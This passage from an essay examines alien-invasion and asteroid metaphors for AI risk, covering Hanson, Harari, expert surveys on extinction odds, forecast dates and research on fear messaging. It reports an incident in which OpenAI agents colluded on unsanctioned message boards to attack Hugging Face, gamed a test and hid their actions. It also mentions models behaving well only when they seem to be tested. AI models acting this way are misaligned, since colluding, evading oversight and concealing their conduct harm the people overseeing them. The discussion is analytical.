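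Hanson means "descendants" literally. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he answers the objection that AI has no DNA by saying that the word is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, and that DNA is only a special case. He counts as "genes" whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and says that most of ours have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He thinks we are now giving AI our taste for laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and he expects AIs to pass these tastes on when they help to build better AIs.

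If Hanson is right, people should treat AI more like a grown-up child than an invader. He dislikes the demand that nobody build an AI until it is totally aligned, which he describes as wanting AI to be eternally enslaved or mind-controlled. He compares this demand to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber and kill the people who stayed. He says there is no rival to be hostile to before any space settlers exist.

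A reader answered this under another of his posts, *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, by arguing that after a few thousand years apart the settlers would be "effectively aliens" and might come back to conquer or enslave the people of Earth. The reader was worried about violence rather than peaceful replacement by a better species, and sharing an ancestor does not protect against violence.

Hanson also says that a rivalry might make sense once both sides exist together. But descendants and their ancestors usually do coexist for a while, and many medieval kings had good reason to fear their sons. A parent can tolerate a child's strange music and politics without tolerating murder. Natural selection helps explain why people love their children, but that doesn't oblige anyone to accept being killed by them.

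Hanson's case also depends on which human habits AI inherits. He lists the attractive parts of our culture, but the models were trained on the unattractive parts too. The Hugging Face agents had picked up something like loyalty to their friends but not much respect for other people's property, and both are human traits.

### One fleet or many products

An alien fleet would arrive all at once, presumably with a shared purpose, whereas AI is arriving as a stream of competing products. Much of this objection also comes from Hanson. He argues that innovation consists mostly of many small gains and that developers test and monitor their agents frequently, so a sudden turn to killing people would be a radical change. An AI that attempted it would have to overwhelm all of humanity "plus all other AIs active at the time". Those AIs would not necessarily take its side. Clever people have never united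 against everyone else, and it isn't obvious why clever machines would.

Developers can also deactivate or retrain a model, which nobody could do to a visitor from space. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it even for research. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and it then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it.

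The same attack shows how a large number of agents can start to act as one. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 used the message board, and they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were already on the board some hours before the attack soon joined in. But agents also duplicated work and quarrelled, and at least one looked at the plan, called it malicious and stayed out. They all came from a single company, and one model accounted for most of the activity, so the incident is little evidence of whether Claude would join forces with a model from OpenAI. Still, copies of one model have the same training and therefore the same faults, which makes a thousand of them much closer to a fleet than a thousand people would be.

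The claim that people correct AI between releases has a similar weakness. The attack took place during testing, before there was a finished product to recall. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Small steps give people time to correct mistakes, but only if somebody notices them. Mistakes are harder to notice when a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, and an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would leave much less time between steps. As long as progress stays gradual, though, the chance to correct AI between releases is still the best objection to comparing its arrival to an alien landing.

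### Invaders and immigrants

Hanson's talk of fear of the "other" amounts to a charge of prejudice. Alien-invasion stories do have an awkward history. H. G. Wells based *The War of the Worlds* (1898) partly on colonial conquest, and his narrator asks readers to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians before judging the Martians too harshly. People who compare AI to an alien fleet draw on that history, even if unknowingly.

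The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", meaning that it decides and creates in ways unlike ours, not that it comes from space. In his 2026 Davos talk, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he also compared AIs to foreigners, saying that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants were AIs. Briefly's *The author of 'Sapiens' says AI is about to create 2 crises* reports that he expected them to bring benefits, such as skills in medicine and teaching, as well as problems.

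Comparing AIs to immigrants is the weakest of the alien images. Immigrants share almost everything that matters with the people they move among, and prejudice against them consists largely of denying this, whereas nobody knows whether an AI has interests at all. If the comparison makes people more afraid of AI, it does so by drawing on a mostly unfair suspicion of immigrants. Immigrants also decide to come, while a company decides where to sell its AI, so a government that wants less of it can deal with the supplier. An immigrant who breaks the law is personally accountable, but Harari himself warns that making AI a legal person could shift accountability away from humans, according to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026*. Calling AIs immigrants encourages people to think of them as persons already.

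Harari used better images in the same talk. TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari* quotes his description of AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, which makes his point about agency without mentioning foreigners. He also told the story of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who in the traditional account came to Britain to fight for its rulers and ended up taking the country. Because the Britons had invited their conquerors, the story is closer to Coxon's summoning than to an invasion from nowhere.

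The charge of xenophobia is much stronger against comparing AI to immigrants than against comparing it to an alien fleet. Immigrants who face hostility usually have little power. A conquest story puts the audience on the weaker side, which is sometimes right to be afraid, as the Tasmanians were of the settlers. A fear's resemblance to prejudice is a good reason to check it against the evidence, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded.

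### Which meanings of "alien" are left

The objections damage the three meanings of "alien" to very different degrees.

| Objection | More capable than us | Different in motives | Hard to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a cultural technology made from human writing | Survives for future systems, which Farrell and colleagues don't rule out | Fails for a model that has no goals; survives for agents, which can pick up goals their makers never intended | Weakened: researchers can read part of a model's reasoning in ordinary words |
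| AIs will be our descendants | Survives: Hanson expects them to create more spectacular minds | Survives: Hanson expects them to differ from us and asks us not to mind | Survives: a common ancestry doesn't make anyone easy to understand |
| AI comes as many products that people correct | Survives, though no single system need be stronger than all the rest | Weakened, as long as developers notice what has gone wrong | Weakened, because researchers can study each model before the next |

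The objection barely affects the 2014 article by Hawking and colleagues or Russell's email, because their arguments require only a more capable mind whose intentions nobody knows. Coxon's fear of a mind we don't understand still has considerable support, but it would have less if methods like Gurnee's came to cover more of what a model does. The objection is strongest against Rosenberg's claim that AI will have values "nothing like ours", because the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in recognizably human ways. They tried to pass a test, helped their friends and tried to hide what they had done.

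## Does AI risk have odds and a date, as an asteroid does?

If people could calculate how dangerous an AI was, as astronomers can for an asteroid, they would have less need to argue about what it might want. Astronomers made such a calculation publicly in early 2025, when an asteroid looked as if it might hit Earth.

### The odds for asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate one region but far too small to threaten humanity. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the odds rose over the next few weeks to 2.3 percent and then, on 18 February, to 3.1 percent, the highest figure NASA had ever recorded for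 an object of that size or larger. New observations brought the figure down to 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent the day after. By the end of the month it was 0.004 percent.

The asteroid hadn't swerved. Its orbit stayed the same, and only the astronomers' knowledge of it changed. They work out such odds roughly as follows:

1. Each observation gives them the asteroid's position in the sky, with a small error.
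2. Because of the errors, many slightly different orbits fit the observations.
3. They follow each of these orbits forward to the date in question, which gives a long corridor of places where the asteroid might be.
4. The impact probability is the share of that corridor that Earth takes up.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the corridor is a straight line and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 12,700 km wide.

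| Stage | Length of corridor | Is Earth inside it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early observations | 1,270,000 km | Yes | 12,700 ÷ 1,270,000 = 1% |
| More observations | 410,000 km | Yes | 12,700 ÷ 410,000 = 3.1% |
| Still more observations | 100,000 km | No | 0 |

As the corridor shrinks, Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the corridor no longer includes Earth. This is why the odds often rise before they drop to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood. After the asteroid Apophis was discovered in 2004, its odds peaked at 2.7 percent and then fell to zero, according to Scientific American. If 2024 YR4 had been on course for Earth, its odds would have kept rising towards 100 percent.

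When 2024 YR4 faded from view that spring, it still had a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers didn't expect to see it again until 2028, but a team found two opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. Those observations cut the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, and the asteroid should now pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

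### Where Tegmark's 10 percent came from

In a 2023 essay, Tegmark claimed that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He linked the claim to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so the figure is based on researchers' opinions, not on a calculated path like an asteroid's. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, a 17 percent response rate.

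AI Impacts asked about disaster in three ways:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
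| Human inability to control advanced AI causes that same outcome | 10% |

The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents gave that figure or more. Tegmark doesn't say which question he had in mind. On the first question, 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave zero. The third fits his claim best, but only some respondents received it, and AI Impacts' published data include about 160 answers to it. All three questions also cover outcomes other than extinction. The second is the plainest, and its median was half of Tegmark's figure.

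The answers to the last two questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. An astronomer would never calculate that an asteroid was more likely to hit France than to hit Earth. AI Impacts points out that different people answered each question, so the difference could be noise, or people may have found the more detailed story easier to believe.

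Tegmark's claim was somewhat overstated in 2023, but it has since become more accurate. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the plain question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers answered at least 10 percent.

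The new survey was larger but had a lower response rate. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. About 760 people gave a figure of 10 percent or more, which is under 4 percent of those invited. The people who didn't reply may think much the same, but nobody knows. In its *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, AI Impacts says it hid the topic in its invitations, paid people to take part and sent many reminders, so that the replies wouldn't come mainly from people who were already worried. These precautions make it hard to dismiss the result as the opinion of a few alarmists. But researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

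### Comparing one person's 10 percent with another's

People who state their estimates publicly tend to give higher figures than the median researcher, but their figures often refer to different outcomes or time periods. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, and that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The article gives no time limit for either figure, and Amodei's phrase doesn't specify how badly, so it's unclear how much the three men disagree.

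The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies between surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The results therefore can't be compared directly with those of AI Impacts, which sound much less severe.

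An estimate can also become common because people repeat it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the plain AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The range was much wider among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, with the middle 90 percent falling between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Their agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence. People read about the surveys too, and some may answer 10 percent next time because they have seen that it is the usual answer.

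Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable, but also said in the interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Axios suggests that people inside an AI laboratory can use a figure of 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

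### Whether opinions can support the argument about consistency

Real astronomers wouldn't be split over an asteroid, as the ones in Tegmark's comparison are, because they all work from the same observations. When concern about the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, NASA put the chance of impact at 3.1 percent and ESA put it at 2.8 percent. AI researchers were much further apart in the survey of December 2024. A quarter of them put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

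Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, but a non-expert can still use the researchers' estimates. Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should take the average, about 18 percent. Even for someone who trusts the worried ones much less, the risk isn't negligible. Anyone who puts it below 1 percent has to be more than 96 percent sure that the quarter who say 25 percent or more are wrong, because even a 4 percent chance that they are right gives 0.04 × 25% = 1%.

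This only works if the researchers know something about the question. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that anyone does. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill us all, and concentrates on the intelligence explosion that many such predictions depend on. Existing systems have improved themselves in limited ways. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training its own language model. But in each case people designed the framework and set the objective. Klainerman sees no sign of a process that would keep itself going. He compares this to attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Over seventy years, biologists have produced many of the parts but have never got them to sustain one another.

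He is right that success with the parts doesn't guarantee success with the whole. But life once arose from chemistry unaided, so biologists' failure to create it in the laboratory shows only that doing so is difficult. He also argues that no objective anyone could give a machine would lead it from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Even if that is true, an AI wouldn't need to match Einstein to design a virus or break into a power grid. He expects people to keep making the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future, but that is also an opinion, with no more calculation behind it than Hubinger's.

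More awkwardly for Tegmark, the researchers themselves don't draw his conclusion. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked them what global pace of AI development over the following five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. It is hard to imagine a third of all astronomers hoping an asteroid would speed up when half of them gave it a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. Portfolio also mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

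The researchers may be inconsistent, or they may not take their own figures very seriously. They may also expect great benefits from AI, whereas an asteroid offers none, and some may think that faster progress by careful developers is safer. Even so, it would be selective to cite their 10 percent figure and ignore their views on how to respond. Most of them, 72 percent, wanted more research on AI safety. The argument about consistency therefore has solid support from the researchers if "an urgent effort" means such research, but much less if it means a halt.

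### Acting on rough odds

In October 2026 the Italian newspaper Domani likened AI to a potentially destructive asteroid because its probability is hard to estimate, unlike well-quantified risks such as climate change and nuclear war. This reverses the usual point, since people have measured the odds of an asteroid impact far better than those of nuclear war, which, like those of AI, are a matter of opinion. Domani's comparison fits an asteroid only in the first nights after its discovery, when astronomers have few observations and the range of possible paths is wide. But AI research may be at a similar stage now, which raises the question of what anyone should do before the range narrows.

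The case for acting starts from the size of the loss. The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg points out that you might leave your umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 10 percent chance of rain, but a 10 percent chance of human extinction is at least worth assessing. Even if the risk is only 1 percent, a policy that reduced it by a tenth would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people alive. A reader commenting on Hanania's article similarly argued that risks of 2 percent and 17 percent call for very similar policies.

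Not knowing the odds can also be a reason for caution. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. People would tell Boeing not to build the plane until it could show that it was safe, without asking how it had calculated the one in ten. They can demand the same proof from AI companies, whereas nobody can be asked to prove an asteroid safe, so people have to estimate its odds themselves. If AI companies have to prove safety, a lack of good odds counts against going ahead.

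The case against begins with an asteroid that once had a 3.1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Nobody launched a spacecraft. Astronomers made more observations, and within days the danger had almost disappeared. Waiting was sensible because the asteroid was small and nearly eight years away, and everyone knew the odds would soon be clearer. Rushing to deflect it could have turned a miss into a hit if the push went in the wrong direction.

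AI policy has the same difficulty, because people who don't know how large the risk is or where it comes from may also be wrong about which policies reduce it. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safer, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead. The calculation about eight million lives depends on the policy working. If the policy is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, the expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

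Waiting for better odds makes sense only if they are coming. Astronomers could be confident that they were, but I. J. Good and his successors have given no date by which the odds for AI will become clear, and eight years of surveys have left AI researchers about as divided as before. This limits the objection, which also applies to some policies more than others. Research into how to check an AI's motives is much less likely to backfire than a pause that only some countries observe. It may also produce better odds, so anyone who finds all the existing estimates worthless has particular reason to fund it.

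### How the notice period has shrunk

People who compare AI to an asteroid or aliens usually say how long we have to prepare. Over twelve years that notice period has become much shorter:

| Year | Who used it | Notice period | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hawking and colleagues | A few decades | 2040s, if "a few" means about three |
| 2016 | Harris | 50 years | 2066 |
| 2019 | Russell | 30 to 50 years | 2049 to 2069 |
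| 2025 | Hinton | About ten years | About 2035 |
| 2026 | Coxon | The end of the decade | About 2030 |

If these were all sightings of one asteroid, the last column would contain a single date. Three decades' notice in 2014 would leave about eighteen years in 2026, but Coxon's warning leaves about four. The entries aren't strictly comparable, because the first four come from illustrations, while Coxon meant the warning in his resignation post literally. Russell's own estimate was much longer than the one in his aliens' email. The reply from Coxon's colleague Hubinger, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, covered a longer period than Coxon's warning, "the next decade", which runs to 2036.

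Researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and combines their answers to find the year by which they give this an even chance. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, and nearly half of that fall came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers whose forecasts change that much in a year evidently didn't know the date very well. Their uncertainty isn't reassuring, because they now expect AI to arrive sooner than they did before.

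The answer also depends heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task. The two achievements sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts says the reason for the gap isn't clear. Forecasters also disagree with one another. A forecasting group called the AI Futures Project titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), while Klainerman doesn't expect anything of the kind for the foreseeable future. Astronomers would be unlikely to claim they had found an asteroid if they couldn't tell whether it was due next year or at the end of the century.

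None of the AI Impacts dates is for superintelligence, which would have to be far better than people, not just better. In his asteroid essay, Tegmark cited a prediction market's forecast that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Researchers in the 2022 survey gave a median 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of first doing every task better, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. If the researchers were right, people might have decades to deal with machines slightly better than themselves before superintelligence appeared. Under the market's forecast they would have only months, so preparations would have to be nearly complete by the time AGI existed.

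### Why the date depends on the builders

The date for superintelligence, unlike an asteroid's, depends partly on how much money and effort people put into it. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if factors like these had been different.

| Change imagined | Less progress (median answer) |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
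| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |

If the answer about funding is right and progress would have been steady, ten years of work on half the money would have produced what actually took six and a half years. AI would have needed about fifteen years to get where it was in 2022, so halving the budget would have delayed it by around five years. These are guesses about a past that never happened, but even if they are badly off, the date is still one that people can move. The figure for computing suggests that cheap hardware did more for AI than extra staff did.

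AI Impacts also told its respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the dates they gave apply only if people carry on much as before, without voters or governments objecting.

Forecasters who try to account for governments also disagree about what governments will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some expected early restrictions on powerful models, partly because Anthropic had already chosen to withhold one. Others expected restrictions later, arguing that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. Two people with identical views about the technology could therefore give different odds of disaster because one is more confident that governments will act well.

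Another reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Quoting their low estimates as evidence that restrictions are unnecessary would be a mistake, since those estimates depend on somebody imposing them. Similarly, if a high estimate frightens governments into acting and nothing terrible happens, the person who gave it will look foolish, even though the warning may be the reason we survived. Astronomers face this problem only if somebody launches a deflection mission, because otherwise the asteroid's path is the same whether or not anyone believes them.

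### What would settle the disagreement

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to check estimates of the risk. Our survival would also be a poor test of them. Suppose the true risk over the next decade is 10 percent, a figure Hinton considers reasonable. There would then be a 90 percent chance that humanity is still here in 2036, and many people would say he was wrong even though his estimate was correct.

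Forecasts of dates are easier to check. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong, and people should trust its next forecast less. They shouldn't conclude that the danger has passed, since most researchers never expected one so soon. Predictions about smaller events can help too. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. Someone who accurately predicts next year's models and accidents deserves more attention on extinction, although that skill may not carry over.

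It would help if people who give odds always said what event they meant, by when, and what they assumed governments would do. Hubinger, Musk and Amodei could then see what they disagree about, and whether they disagree more or less than their figures suggest.

Some of the disagreement is about things researchers can observe. Klainerman expects that advances requiring new ideas will continue to come from people. He would have to reconsider if AI systems began making such advances one after another, without anyone choosing the problems or setting the objectives. If companies spent several more years and hundreds of billions of dollars trying to achieve this and failed, people who expect an intelligence explosion should lower their estimates.

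The closest equivalent to the Webb observations would be a reliable way to identify a model's aims. One team could train a model to pursue a hidden aim, and a second team could try to discover that aim. If the second team nearly always succeeded, even with the most capable models, that would be a good reason to lower the estimated odds of disaster, while repeated failure would be a reason to raise them. Either result would be more convincing if Hubinger and Klainerman had each written down beforehand how much it would change his mind.

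## Do these comparisons make people think nothing can be done?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI to an asteroid or aliens changes what people think they can do about it. Critics worry that the comparisons encourage fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. Campaigners hope the comparisons will spur people to act. Both are guessing how audiences will react, since the evidence is indirect and comes from research on other dangers and other ways of talking about AI.

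A fatalist lacks efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that they, or their group, can take it. People can be afraid without being fatalistic. Someone who smells smoke may be terrified and still run for the fire extinguisher. A comparison might only frighten people, or it might make them fatalistic without frightening them much.

### Showing Americans arguments about AI

The closest thing to a direct test is an informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause extinction or substantially disempower people. Each then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again.

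One argument was close to the alien comparison because it presented AI as a "second species" that could dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. None of the arguments involved an asteroid, but one appealed to expert opinion, as Tegmark's asteroid comparison does.

In the main round, with 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument. The second-species argument did better, but the most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control.

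These rankings are shaky, because only about 45 people read each argument. AI Impacts included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. Still, the argument from expert opinion did poorly, which should worry anyone who relies on Tegmark's asteroid comparison. A reader suggested that the argument may have reassured participants, because it mentioned experts who put the risk at about 5 percent, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent. Tegmark's 10 percent could have the same effect on anyone who had guessed higher.

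In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. If a speaker on television compares AI to an asteroid and a critic replies, viewers could therefore end up less worried than before.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) also suggests that appeals to authority persuade some audiences but not others. Engagious, a research firm, had focus groups turn dials to show their reactions as they heard a message about AI risk. In July 2026 the message cited the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many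 were horrified, and the catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason for the result. But the result makes sense, because listeners have to imagine what they would do about an asteroid, while the attack is something an AI system has already done.

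Participants in the August groups also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. Even if a speaker avoids asteroids and aliens, the audience may still compare AI to something else. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the metaphors people use for AI, treats those metaphors as clues to opinions that people find hard to put into words. The alien comparison would replace a friendlier picture for the people who see AI as an assistant or a companion, but it might be an improvement for someone already thinking of the Terminator.

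A comparison can also irritate people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looks at objections to a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash from people who care about the other threat or don't find the comparison credible, though the data don't clearly show this. Comparing AI to an asteroid is less likely to cause the first reaction, since few people will feel that AI is taking attention away from asteroids, but comparing it to an alien arrival may seem less credible.

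### When people are to blame for the damage

If the comparisons make AI seem like a natural hazard, people may be less angry about it. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, report four experiments in which participants judged the same harm more negatively when humans had caused it. Siegrist (2018) gives the wording of one pair of stories, in which a large oil leak into the sea kills more than 1,200 birds. The oil comes from a platform in one story and seeps naturally through cracks in the sea floor in the other.

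Siegrist and Sütterlin regard this as a bias, since the same number of birds die either way. They may be right about how people judge the damage, but anger at an oil company is more useful than anger at a natural seep, because the company can repair its platform. If comparing AI to an asteroid makes people judge it as they judge the seep, they may be less inclined to demand that anyone change what they are doing.

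The experiments don't show how large this effect would be for AI. Participants judged fairly minor damage that had already happened. When the possible damage is everyone's death, people may be so appalled that the cause makes little difference to how bad they think it is, though the cause could still affect what they want done.

Shreedhar and Mourato (2020), in *Linking Human Destruction of Nature to COVID-19 Increases Support for Wildlife Conservation*, measured the effect on support for policy more directly. On 3 June 2020 they randomly assigned 1,081 people in Britain to read one of four articles made to look like BBC news. The first was about a Scottish monument. The second said that the coronavirus may have jumped from wild animals to people in a Wuhan market. The third added that human destruction of nature may help such viruses spread, and the fourth also mentioned President Trump's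 suggestion that the virus came from a laboratory.

Participants then rated their support for stricter regulation of the wildlife trade, a tax on red and processed meat, and a ban on most commercial trade in wild animals. They also rated how responsible firms and governments were for protecting wildlife. All averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Article | Support for the trade ban | Support for the three policies | Responsibility of firms and governments |
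|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish monument | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.40 |
| Animals | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.45 |
| Animals and human destruction of nature | 4.24 | 3.99 | 4.56 |
| The same, plus the laboratory | 4.14 | 3.90 | 4.49 |

Support for all three policies was highest when the article included the human cause. For the trade ban, the odds of a more favourable answer were 68 percent higher than among people who had read about the monument, though the average rose by only about a quarter of a point. The more relevant comparison is between the animal article and the one that added people, where support for the three policies together rose by 0.13 points (P = 0.04), a small increase that is only just statistically significant.

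The article with the human cause was also longer and said that destroying nature was dangerous, so it's not surprising that its readers became keener on protecting nature. This makes it harder to attribute the change to blame. But naming the companies that build AI would likewise do more than assign blame, since it would also point to something governments could regulate.

Naming a culprit doesn't always make people more willing to help. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues found across four studies that people were more willing to give money after natural disasters than after ones caused by humans. Shreedhar and Mourato also describe research in which people are less willing to pay to fix a problem when they think a negligent firm should do it. But these results don't imply that people would oppose restrictions on AI companies, since someone who refuses to pay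 for damage because a company caused it may be very happy to see that company restrained.

### Fear needs something to do

People can be angry at a company and blame it, yet still think it unstoppable. The extended parallel process model, developed by the communication researcher Kim Witte, describes how people respond to frightening messages. According to the model, people who think a threat is serious try to reduce it if they believe they can. If they feel helpless, they may try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. *Warning Messages in Crisis Communication* calls this response "fear control" and treats it as maladaptive because it doesn't reduce the danger.

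If Witte's model is right, comparing AI to an alien arrival should make people feel more helpless than comparing it to an asteroid strike, even though critics usually call the asteroid comparison fatalistic. Most people who picture an asteroid also picture a rocket going up to meet it, so they have an idea of what success would look like, but they have no such idea for a far more advanced alien civilisation.

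But frightening messages seem to work better than one might expect from the model. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 papers with 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61 percent of the people in the comparison groups. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do, as Witte would predict, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired.

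This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening comparison is worse than silence unless it includes instructions. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because much of this research concerns health, where someone afraid of cancer can stop smoking or book a screening. No private citizen can stop a company from training a model, so for AI it matters whether people think they can do something together. A speaker therefore needs to tell them about a bill or a treaty as well as the danger.

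People may also fear AI partly because they lack control over it. Broad and Metz wrote *AI could possibly end humanity* for the New York Times in the week of Coxon's warning. They asked James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, why some dangers cause more alarm than others. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said. People think flying is more dangerous than driving, though it isn't. AI "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control", so it causes great concern.

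On Hammitt's account, an alien mind should cause more alarm than an asteroid whose path astronomers can calculate, because it is less familiar and less controllable. But on Witte's account, the feeling of having no control also makes people give up. Campaigners who stress how little anyone could do against aliens may therefore raise concern while weakening people's belief that anything can be done.

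Hammitt's point is also a reason not to treat public alarm as a measure of the danger. Broad and Metz quote Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would worry far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI doing so. They also report that NASA puts the risk of an asteroid endangering human existence this century at essentially zero. Yet they suggest that humanity might well unite against an asteroid that really was on its way. If so, comparing AI to an asteroid could make people think of cooperation as well as helplessness.

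Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and pay less attention to things they can't relate to their own lives. The first is the most doubtful. It draws on research in which thoughts of death make people cling to their existing beliefs, but Many Labs 4, a large attempt to repeat one of the central experiments, failed to find the effect.

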